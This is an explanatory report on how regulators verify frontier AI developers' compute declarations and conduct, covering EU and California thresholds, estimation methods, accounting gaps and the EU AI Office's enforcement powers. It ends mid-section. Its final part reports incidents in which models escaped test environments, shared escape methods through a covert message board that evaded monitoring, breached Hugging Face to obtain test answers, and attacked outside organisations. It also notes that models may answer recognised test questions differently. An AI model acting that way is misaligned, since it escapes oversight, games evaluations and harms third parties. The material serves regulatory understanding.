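# How a regulator can establish facts about AI development it cannot directly observe

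## The facts at issue and who holds the evidence

Governments have begun to regulate advanced artificial intelligence by placing duties on the companies that build the most capable models. The European Union and California already do this, and New York will follow on 1 January 2027, according to Kodama and Chen's *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026), a guide for the staff of AI companies. A developer (the company or body that trains a model) must, for example, assess catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. Whether it has done so depends largely on what happens on its own computers, which may be in another country. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science written for governments, finds that policymakers and the public have limited knowledge of how developers build, test and safeguard most advanced models. They know least about models that a company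 uses only internally.

A regulator that cannot observe AI development directly has to rely on the evidence it leaves behind. Tax and nuclear inspectors work the same way, and a regulator can learn from their experience which kinds of evidence to trust. This section starts with the stages of a model's development, because each stage leaves different evidence with different parties.

### How a frontier model is made

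A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which software uses to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers begin by collecting and cleaning enormous amounts of text, images and other data. In pre-training, the next and most expensive stage, chips process the data and gradually adjust the weights. One continuous process of this kind is called a training run. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which some developers own and others rent.

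Pre-training produces a base model with broad knowledge but unrefined behaviour. In post-training, developers refine the model, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones, and alternate between refining and testing it until they are satisfied with the results. "The model" is therefore a series of versions, and each test result applies only to the version tested. The developer then adds other components, such as a chat interface or a filter that blocks harmful requests. It may have its own staff use the system, release it to customers, or do both. After release, it keeps adjusting the system, often without repeating pre-training.

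Much of this process routinely generates records. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026), a proposal for making claims about training checkable, lists what a developer could preserve from a run: the versions of the data and code, the type of chip, the start and end times, a checksum of the logs and a digest of the finished model. A digest is a short string of characters computed from a file. Changing even one weight changes the digest, so two parties can compare digests to check whether they hold the same model.

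| Stage | Traces the developer holds | Traces other people hold |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Datasets, filtering code, lists of sources | Data contractors' agreements and invoices |
| Pre-training | Code, settings, logs, saved weights | Invoices from chip sellers or cloud companies, electricity bills, the visible building |
| Post-training and testing | Intermediate versions, test scripts, results | Reports by outside testers, if the developer engaged any |
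| Internal use | Staff prompts, outputs, access logs | Very little |
| Release and updates | Usage records, history of changes | Outputs that customers receive, and the weights if the developer publishes them |

Employees know something about every stage, and they can take that knowledge outside the company. Physical traces are harder to hide than files but also harder to interpret. Chips stay busy after training, because running a finished model (inference) needs them too. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, inference for a widely used system can eventually use several orders of magnitude more computation than training. A large electricity bill therefore shows that a data centre is doing a lot of computation, but not whether it is serving customers or training an unannounced model.

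### What a regulator needs to know

Nobody can reliably tell whether a model is dangerous by examining the model itself. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* notes that even developers struggle to verify many properties of their own models directly. A regulator must therefore ask mostly about developers' conduct, and five facts matter most.

A regulator may need to know how much computation went into training, since this usually determines whether the law applies. It may also need to know whether the developer ran the tests it says it ran and got the results it reports, and whether the released model is the one that was tested. An honest test report is of little use if the developer later trained the model further or removed a filter that was in place during the test. An inspector with access to both sets of weights could compare their digests, but a customer who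 sees only outputs could not.

The fourth fact is internal use, about which the law gives outsiders little information. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of California's statute, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, and defines "deploy" as making the model available to a third party. A model that stays inside the company therefore doesn't require this report. The largest developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but they write both the assessments and the summary.

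The remaining fact to establish is whether an undeclared model exists. Such a model has no test report to check and may have no customers to ask. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that examining public products would miss non-public uses, such as large disinformation operations and unsafe research.

### Correctness and completeness

Nuclear inspectors use "correctness" to mean that what a declaration contains is true, and "completeness" to mean that it omits nothing it should contain. Under the standard agreements that follow from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has the right and the obligation to verify both, as UNIDIR's *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020) explains.

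Correctness is the easier standard to check because an inspector who has a declaration knows where to look. Suppose a developer declares one training run, from March to June, in a named data centre. The regulator can ask for the logs and compare them with the bills. It might also have part of the run repeated. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes operators keeping registries of their chips' activity that are detailed enough for a trusted data centre to redo a job and check whether the results match. A match is good evidence that the declared job took place, but it doesn't show what the same chips did in July or what other chips were doing in another building.

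To close that gap, the regulator needs evidence about everything the developer did. It has to account for every chip-hour (one chip available for one hour) in every known data centre, including hours spent on lawful work the developer would prefer to keep secret. It also needs some reason to believe there are no other data centres. No single document can establish that the account is complete, because one hidden run would make that claim false.

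Baker and colleagues make the structure explicit by splitting verification into four claims:

- The declared work happened as described.
- The declared work complied with the rules.
- The known data centres did no large undeclared work.
- No large undeclared data centres or collections of chips exist.

If all four claims are true, the developer broke no rule on a large scale, by which Baker and colleagues mean using thousands of advanced chips over several months. The scheme may not detect smaller violations.

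A developer that wants to cheat will do so on whichever of the four claims the regulator checks worst, so the chance of catching a rational cheat is roughly the lowest of the four detection rates. If three checks succeed 90% of the time and the fourth succeeds 20% of the time, that chance is about 20%, and improving the three good checks to 99% doesn't raise it. The rule is approximate, since a developer might also combine several violations that are each too small to count as large-scale. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer against this, such as halving the threshold for each check.

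Nuclear inspections show how hard it is to verify that a state has declared everything. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) once concentrated on the facilities that states had declared. The Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* recounts how the discovery of Iraq's undeclared nuclear activities in 1991 exposed the flaw in this approach, after which the agency's governing bodies reaffirmed its duty to look for undeclared material as well. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) notes that the agency has reached its "broader conclusion", that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, for 75 states and is still evaluating another 63 with the same agreements in force. In its report for 2024, the IAEA could vouch only for the declared material of states still under evaluation.

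Findings can also come very late. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) assessed that three Iranian sites were part of an undeclared programme that ran until the early 2000s. The IAEA reported that Iran had tried to sanitise the sites, but inspectors could still ask about the presence of nuclear material. A developer that deletes its logs may leave no comparable trace. A delay of twenty years would also be too long for an AI regulator that needs an answer before a model's release.

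### Why the law counts computation

The EU and California both use a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which their strictest rules apply to a model. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The developer can contest the presumption by showing what the model can and cannot do, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and makes it part of the definition of a frontier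 model. Disputes in California over whether the law covers a model are therefore more likely to depend on how much compute was used to train it, while those in the EU may depend on its abilities. A regulator in California must be able to verify the compute figure to determine which developers the law covers.

Lawmakers chose training compute as the measure for practical reasons. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that more training compute generally brings more capability, and that a developer cannot easily cut it without making a worse model. Developers can estimate the figure before training begins, and outsiders can in principle check it afterwards. Because large runs are expensive, a high threshold also spares small companies and universities, which was one of the California legislature's stated aims. Testing capabilities directly gives an answer only after training,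 there is no standard method for it, and a developer could train a model to score badly on purpose.

Chips also suit a regulator that has to gather facts from a distance, because they are physical objects and come from very few suppliers. The UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates that one company, TSMC, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Baker and colleagues argue that electricity is less suitable because it has too many other uses, and that data and algorithms are less suitable because they take up too little space.

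Training compute still has serious weaknesses as a proxy for danger. It is a rough measure, and some specialised biology models need little of it. The compute needed to reach a given capability also falls as algorithms improve. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research in which better algorithms contributed the equivalent of a doubling of training compute every nine months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of 16 in three years, so a model that once needed 10^26 FLOP would need about 6 × 10^24, which is below even the European threshold.

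There is also no agreed way to count training compute. Published estimates often include only the final pre-training run. The EU also counts fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data, while California also counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. A developer could therefore honestly give three different totals for one model, which leaves a dishonest developer room to pick the most convenient one.

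California's legislators were partly aware of the problem. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* describes a review of the definitions, due by 1 January 2027, that must consider whether parties other than the developer can verify who is covered. But the legislators also removed a requirement for independent audits from the bill to meet objections, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The review is needed because the largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP by the time the *International AI Safety Report 2026* appeared.

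### What a developer can move abroad

A developer that wants to avoid scrutiny can move some of the evidence out of a regulator's reach. It can re-register the company in another country and transfer staff there. It can also move training abroad without moving staff, because engineers can operate data centres remotely. The UN Scientific Advisory Board names renting data-centre capacity in other jurisdictions as a way around checks that depend on tracking where chips are.

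Customers are harder to move. Kodama and Chen explain that the EU's safety duties for models above its threshold apply to any company whose model is deployed in the EU, so a developer can escape them only by giving up that market. The duties have less hold over a model that the developer keeps for its own use abroad. Chip supply is also slow to move, since relocating a developer does not create another chipmaker like TSMC. A training run that needs a hundred thousand chips also needs a large site with enough power, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes progress in spreading training over several data centres, which makes many projects less dependent on large central sites.

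### Five questions to ask of any evidence

Baker and colleagues judged verification methods by their effectiveness, false alarms, confidentiality, security, set-up time and cost. A regulator deciding how far to rely on a piece of evidence can narrow these criteria to five questions.

1. Who controls it? A log on the developer's server passes through the developer's hands before the regulator sees it. A cloud company's invoice does not, but a developer that owns its chips receives no such invoice.
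2. What does it cover? Evidence may concern one run, one building or the whole company. Much of it bears on correctness and hardly at all on completeness.
3. How could the developer falsify it? Forgery and deletion are the obvious methods. A developer might also recognise a regulator's test questions and have the system answer them differently.
4. How often does it cast suspicion on the innocent? Suppose a check catches nine violations in ten and wrongly flags one honest training run in twenty. Among 100 runs, two of which break the rules, it will flag about seven, and about five of those will be honest.
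5. Does it survive relocation? An order to hand over server logs may be hard to enforce once the servers and the company are abroad. A regulator can still put questions to a model on sale in its own country, wherever the servers stand.

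## Checking the training compute a developer declares

In both the EU and California, the strictest rules depend on a training compute figure that the developer supplies. Developers usually calculate it either from the size of the model and its data or from the number of chips and how long they ran. A regulator that obtains both estimates can compare them without access to the developer's machines.

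### Two ways to estimate training compute

The parameter-based estimate needs only two facts:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the individual numbers that make up the weights. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that software divides text into before a model processes it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains where the 6 comes from. In the forward pass, the model processes a token and makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter. In the backward pass, software works out how to adjust each parameter to improve the prediction, which takes about four more.

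For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, the formula should include only the active ones. The formula leaves out the extra computation needed to relate distant parts of a long text to each other, but this usually makes little difference. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%.

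The hardware-based estimate starts from the chips:

Training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the largest number of operations a chip can theoretically perform per second. It depends on how precisely the chip stores numbers. NVIDIA's H100, a common training chip, has a peak of about 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers and roughly twice that with 8-bit numbers. Utilisation is the share of the peak that chips actually achieve. It is typically between 20% and 60% when training language models, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or for earlier calculations to finish.

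The hardware estimate covers everything the chips did during the period, whatever the training method, but it cannot distinguish one kind of work from another. The parameter estimate can be calculated separately for each stage, but it requires details of the model and its data that developers often treat as trade secrets. Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the hardware estimate for regulation, with the parameter estimate as a cross-check.

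### A worked discrepancy

Suppose a developer declares 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. The model has 10^11 parameters and the developer trained it on 1.3 × 10^13 tokens. Multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens, and then by 6, gives exactly the declared figure.

The developer also reports that it used 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, at 40% utilisation. Together they perform 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second, so the declared training should have taken 1.95 million seconds, or about 23 days. If the cluster was in use for 60 days, however, the hardware estimate is about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, or 2.7 times the declared figure.

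Honest estimates from the two methods also differ. Erben and colleagues compared the methods for 23 models whose developers had published enough detail, and found that the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. They cite earlier work in which the methods differed by at most a factor of two, even when researchers had to guess some of the inputs. They treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as implausible and as evidence that the developer has broken the rules. A gap of 2.7 is larger than honest estimation would normally produce, but it is far from proof that the developer broke the rules. It gives the regulator a reason to ask what happened on the other 37 days, which amount to about 9 million chip-hours.

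The gap may have an innocent explanation. The cluster could have spent those days testing the model, serving customers or running failed experiments. Utilisation could also have been lower than the developer thought, although it would have to be about 15%, below the usual range, to explain the whole gap. The cluster performs about 3.5 × 10^23 operations a day, so if it spent just over six of the 37 days on work that legally counts as training, the model is above the EU threshold.

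Erben and colleagues suggest requiring both estimates and applying the threshold to their geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. In this example the mean is about 1.3 × 10^25, so the stricter rules would apply. (An annex to the same study recommends the harmonic mean instead, which gives 1.1 × 10^25 and the same outcome.)

The EU did not adopt this rule. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let a developer choose any method, provided that the result is, in its best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A developer could therefore declare 7.8 × 10^24 when the true figure was just over the 10^25 threshold, and still be within the permitted error. A regulator would do well to look closely at any declaration between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25.

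### Why matching figures prove little

A basic weakness of the comparison is that every number in it comes from the developer. A developer hiding a larger run can choose a false total and work backwards to find inputs that fit. In the example, it could report 23 days of use instead of 60, or about 3,800 chips instead of 10,000.

A developer that under-declares its compute doesn't need the hardware estimate to match the declared figure exactly. If it reports 20% utilisation instead of 40%, the hardware estimate falls to 1.3 times the declared figure, a smaller gap than the average between honest estimates. Reporting the chips' peak speed for 16-bit numbers when they were using 8-bit numbers would have the same effect.

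The two estimates may also not be independent even when nobody is lying. Engineers commonly calculate utilisation by dividing the number of tokens the cluster processes per second by the most it could process. That maximum is calculated from the number of parameters and the factor of 6. Multiplying utilisation by chips, peak speed and time therefore gives back 6 × parameters × tokens, so the two estimates have to agree. For the comparison to be meaningful, a regulator needs a record of how busy the chips were that doesn't rely on the developer's token count.

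Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing estimates would not detect fraudulent reporting. They write that direct verification would require the regulator or a trusted third party to have access to the hardware. The comparison can still expose mistakes, careless omissions and lies that the developer has not kept consistent across its paperwork. Cheating becomes harder as more figures have to agree with each other. The study suggests a third estimate based on the electricity used in training, since EU developers already have to document energy consumption.

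To check a developer's declared training compute, a regulator would benefit more from an outside figure, which a cloud company's bills could supply, than from another figure from the developer. A model that performs much better than its declared compute would predict also warrants investigation.

Asking for more detailed logs has practical limits. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some piece of hardware fails about every 30 minutes, and separate logs for every chip would be unwieldy. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators consider accepting averages for the number of chips in use, their utilisation and the total running time. Averages are much easier to review but also easier to make up.

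### What counts as training compute

A developer can declare less compute than it used without falsifying anything if the rules let it leave some out. The European Commission's general principle is that developers should count all compute that contributed or will contribute to a model's capabilities, but it lists exceptions, some of which could be large.

Synthetic data, meaning training material that a model generates, is one of the harder cases. If the data is not publicly accessible, the Commission counts the compute used to generate it, including any samples the developer discarded. Its example is a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. Discarded samples can add a lot of compute. Generating a token takes a forward pass, about two operations per parameter, while training on it takes six. If the generating model is the same size as the one in training and generates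 ten tokens for each one kept, the total is 26 operations per parameter for each kept token. A developer that applied the usual formula only to the tokens it kept would report less than a quarter of this.

The Commission does not count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because a developer may be unable to distinguish that data from other public data. On a literal reading, a developer could publish its own synthetic data and stop counting the compute that produced it. Erben and colleagues would go further and exclude compute for any synthetic data that other training runs could reuse, though they note that the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities whose compute counts.

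Reinforcement learning raises a similar problem. A model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well, so much of the compute goes into producing the attempts. DeepMind's Go-playing system AlphaGo Zero is an extreme case. According to Erben and colleagues, it used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and only 10^11 to train on the result, so a count that left out the search would miss more than 99% of the compute. They would include the search because the moves depended on the model's state at that moment and would have been much less useful for training a different model.

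The clearest gap in the EU's count of training compute is in distillation, where a developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". This takes much less compute than training an equally good student from scratch, but the Commission does not require the developer to include the compute used to train the teacher. The Commission also leaves out the compute used to train reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning.

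*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) argues that exceptions like these invite abuse. It cites the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model. That figure left out the cost of R1, the stronger model used as a teacher in training V3.

They start from the principle that a developer should count all the compute it uses on a project, including compute for datasets, teacher models and abandoned versions. They allow two exemptions. A developer may leave out open resources obtained free from others, but regulators may want to count anything the same developer released shortly beforehand, for example in the previous six months. That would prevent it from publishing a half-finished model and then treating it as a free resource. The developer may also leave out work whose only purpose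 is to reduce risks to society, such as removing child abuse material from the training data, so that the rules do not discourage precautions.

The other principles concern how to report the count and set the thresholds. Developers may use reasonable estimates where exact figures are unavailable, but they must produce an itemised report that an auditor can check, with a justification for each estimate and exemption. Thresholds for cost and compute should apply separately, because a developer can trade one for the other. It can, for example, spend less money by generating training data by machine instead of paying people to write it, but this uses more compute. Regulators should also update the thresholds and the accounting standards regularly.

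| Activity | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data | Counts, unless the data is public | Doesn't count if other runs could reuse the data | Counts, unless the developer got it free from others |
| Training a teacher model | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Counts, with the same exception |
| Discarded versions and failed experiments | Don't count if they only taught staff something | Don't count | Count |
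| Testing the model | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Counts, unless its only purpose is to reduce risks to society |

Casper and colleagues most sharply criticize the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies that published guidance on measuring compute in 2024. They say the Forum recommends counting only end-to-end training and leaving out discarded branches and "recomputation", in which chips repeat a calculation because storing the first result would take too much memory. Like the Forum, the Commission leaves out recomputation. It also leaves out most exploratory research. The Commission is stricter than the Forum on private synthetic data, but closer to the Forum than to Casper and colleagues on abandoned work.

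The narrower count is reasonable if the threshold is meant to indicate what a model can do, because a failed experiment adds nothing to the model. But a regulator checking for hidden work wants to know where all the chip-hours went, and a developer could conceal such work by attributing 37 days to "exploratory research". An itemised report serves both purposes, because the regulator can count only the lines that meet the legal definition and still ask for evidence about the others.

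Such reports are feasible, at least on a small scale. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning (2026)*, an academic study, lists about 61,000 H100 chip-hours, broken down by experiment. About 48,000 of those hours went to the original experiments, for which the study lists failed runs, calibration and pilots separately, at about 1,000 hours. The total excludes a further 3,500 chip-hours spent generating tasks and environments. It also excludes the use of other companies' models, for which the study paid about $2,800 and gives no chip-hours. Even a careful report can therefore have more than one defensible total. A frontier developer's report would be far longer, and the regulator would still need a way to check the entries.

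The Commission's definitions are also open to challenge, because its guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A developer that disputes whether an activity counts toward training compute may be making a legal argument in good faith, so a regulator should treat that dispute separately from whether the developer's figures are accurate.

### Whether compute still indicates capability

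Some critics think compute is the wrong thing to measure. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that smaller models often outperform larger ones and that the relationship between compute and capability is becoming less predictable. According to Erben and colleagues, she also objected that compute thresholds have no clear scientific basis, ignore factors such as data quality, and rely on fixed numbers that soon go out of date.

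Changes in training methods have strengthened her case. In a 2025 article written with contributors from Google DeepMind, the research group Epoch AI estimated that pre-training accounted for 90–99% of training compute when lawmakers drafted the AI Act. Since then, developers have put much more into reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to make models better at working through problems. Even a small amount of this training can improve a model considerably. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI's o1 was based on GPT-4o and that the additional training took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy rose from 48% for GPT-4o to 77% for o1, although o1 also spent longer on each answer.

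Most developers do not publish how they divide their compute between training stages. DeepSeek is an exception. Its R1 model used roughly 20% of its training compute after pre-training. Epoch AI found that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. At that pace, a stage that used a tenth as much compute as pre-training would catch up within about five months. Growth could not continue at that rate for long afterwards unless the supply of chips grew to match. Even so, the 2025 figures are probably a poor guide to the models of late 2026, so a regulator that wants the current split will have to ask developers for it.

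Tools such as web search or code execution may also make a model much more capable, and adding them requires no training compute.

Defenders of the thresholds mostly accept these points but reply that compute only has to identify the models that deserve a closer look. Epoch AI still expects new capabilities to appear first among the models that use the most compute, and notes that compute can be compared across companies. Erben and colleagues would use the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and would review the threshold twice a year. They note that the Commission can individually designate smaller models that turn out to be dangerous.

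This is a good defence of compute as a first filter, but the power to designate a model helps only if the Commission learns about the model in some other way. A developer below the threshold has no duty to notify the Commission on the basis of compute. Its declaration could be accurate even if its model were as capable as those above the threshold. Erben and colleagues accept that compute thresholds would stop working if developers kept reusing the same base models and improving them with little extra compute, though they saw no sign of this in 2025.

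Meanwhile, the EU's threshold now covers too many models to single out the most advanced. Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10^26 FLOP for this reason. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the existing threshold in the following months. The Commission had not committed to changing it, although an internal note had listed a review among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). As more models pass the threshold, the same staff have more declarations to check.

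The shift to reinforcement learning also makes declared compute harder to check. The parameter formula works best when a developer trains a model once on a fixed set of tokens. When most of the work is generating attempts and discarding the failures, the developer has to record the tokens it generated as well as those it trained on. If it records only the tokens it trained on, the two estimates will differ even if the developer does not intend to deceive.

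### When a developer must notify

Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold of 10^25 FLOP or learning that it will. The Commission interprets this to mean that a developer should estimate its total compute before the main pre-training run starts, because companies have to plan such runs and reserve chips for them in advance. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the two weeks begin. If it doesn't, the developer must keep monitoring the total. The notification has to give the compute to two significant figures and describe how the developer estimated it.

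Erben and colleagues examined when a developer can reasonably be said to know how much compute a training run will use. Three to twelve months before training, the developer may have only a rough plan. Small-scale experiments in the final weeks make the estimate more reliable. They favour notification when the developer commits its chips to the run, a few days to four weeks before it begins, because by then it knows how many chips it will use and roughly for how long. This gives the regulator some warning but no model to examine yet, so they recommend further reports after training and again when the model is final.

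A regulator can check the date of that commitment. In the worked example, the developer reserved 10,000 chips for 60 days, enough for about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If it never notified the Commission, it should be able to show what else it planned to do with the chips. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that fail to notify.

Continuous training makes it much harder to identify when a developer knew its model would cross the threshold. A developer may keep updating a model for months or years, and the European Commission treats all later development by the same company as part of the same model, so the compute keeps adding up after release. The developer in the example could release its model at 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP and cross the threshold a year later through a series of small updates, none of which would look like a major training run.

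The rule is different when another company does the additional training. That company normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

For continuous training, Erben and colleagues suggest moving the duty to the point when a developer commits to a programme it expects to cross the threshold within a set period. That would restore a definite date, but the date would depend on the developer's own forecast. A company could plan its updates one quarter at a time and truthfully report that no current plan would cross the threshold. A regulator can limit this by asking for a running total of training compute at fixed intervals, whatever the developer expects to do next.

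## What a regulator can demand from a developer by law

A developer has little reason to explain 37 unaccounted-for days on its cluster unless the law requires it to, as EU law now does. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal demands three weeks later. American states rely more on documents that developers must publish or file without being asked, and US federal investigators have so far had to use consumer-protection law.

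### The EU's powers in order of use

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, normally starts by using its power under Article 91 of the Act to demand documents and any other information it needs to judge whether a developer complies. Some of these documents should already exist, because developers must write technical documentation that gives, among other things, the compute they used and how long training took. A developer from outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps a copy of this documentation for ten years after the model's release. Each request must state its legal basis, a deadline and the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The developer's lawyers may write the reply, but the developer remains responsible for it.

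The first requests, titled "Simple request for information", went out on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. The Commission asked how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside testers and how they monitor a model's use after release, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, later added that the security questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). If a developer doesn't reply, the Commission can send a second request and may fine the developer for ignoring it.

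Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can evaluate the model itself if the developer's answers are insufficient. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, for example after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise the Commission. The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. Before requesting access to the model, the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about internal testing and safeguards.

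Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, access can include programming interfaces (through which software sends questions to a model), source code, weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. Officials may ask to inspect and change the state of the system while they are using it. They can have every level of access that the developer gives its own employees, and the developer may not impose technical limits that would seriously impede the evaluation.

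Officials with access to the weights can compare hashes to check that the model they are testing is the version on sale. The Commission can also require the developer to turn off any logging of the evaluation, which makes it harder for the developer to learn the test questions and train later versions to pass them. But unless the Commission's experts can check the systems themselves, it has to take the developer's word that logging is off.

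Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation lets officials enter a building, seize a server or question staff under oath. EU competition officials, by contrast, can inspect a company's offices. The access provisions centre on the model. They mention the infrastructure that hosts it, but not the cluster that trained it or the other work that cluster did. The Commission could ask for the cluster's logs under Article 91, but the developer would choose which copies to send.

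The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list or by public procurement, or appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly. Most panel members are academics, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. When it judges an expert's independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. This flexibility is probably necessary, because many of the people who know how to test frontier models have worked for or with the companies that build them. A developer may object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

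Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk found in an evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, based on preliminary evidence of an infringement and before it opens formal proceedings.

Finally, under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Fines apply to failures to cooperate as well as to breaches of the safety duties, so a developer that withholds access or gives a misleading answer can be fined even if its model turns out to be harmless. The Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a response. It must also act within five years of the end of the conduct. Each information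 request restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time in court. Concealment discovered after twenty years, as in the Iranian case, would normally be too old to punish.

A regulator also needs people to use these powers. Before the powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

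### The first test of the EU's powers

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In both cases the models were acting as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own using software tools.

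In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters reconstructs the first case from a talk two OpenAI employees gave in Las Vegas on 5 August. Several copies of an unreleased model were taking tests in separate, closed environments. They turned an internal tool for distributing software into a message board, where they shared ways of getting out. OpenAI found the board, reset it and closed the gaps that had allowed it, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days. The models eventually broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to a test. OpenAI's monitoring did not catch any of this. An unrelated outage brought it to light about two months later.

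OpenAI's own report followed on 26 August. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the company acknowledged in the report that it had seen models escaping in late May and had let the evaluation run. The talk and the report do not show exactly who at OpenAI knew what, and when. Dated internal messages could probably settle that, but companies seldom publish them voluntarily.

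OpenAI also filed a serious incident report with the Commission, although *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) questions whether the Act required one. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report on a separate security incident known as RubyGems (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The AI Office knew about that incident and was in contact with the company. The Act requires developers to report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but does not make entirely clear how serious an incident has to be.

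Both companies voluntarily gave the Commission documents about the summer's breaches. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) sets out Euronews' findings in detail. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) had already reported the requests on 9 October.

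*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The question about the number of incidents is the most useful, because a company that accurately describes two incidents but leaves out a third has given an incomplete answer, for which the Commission can fine it.

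By 6 December the process had not moved beyond information requests. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that officials were still assessing both replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings to open in December or January.

### Whether the research exemption covers the incidents

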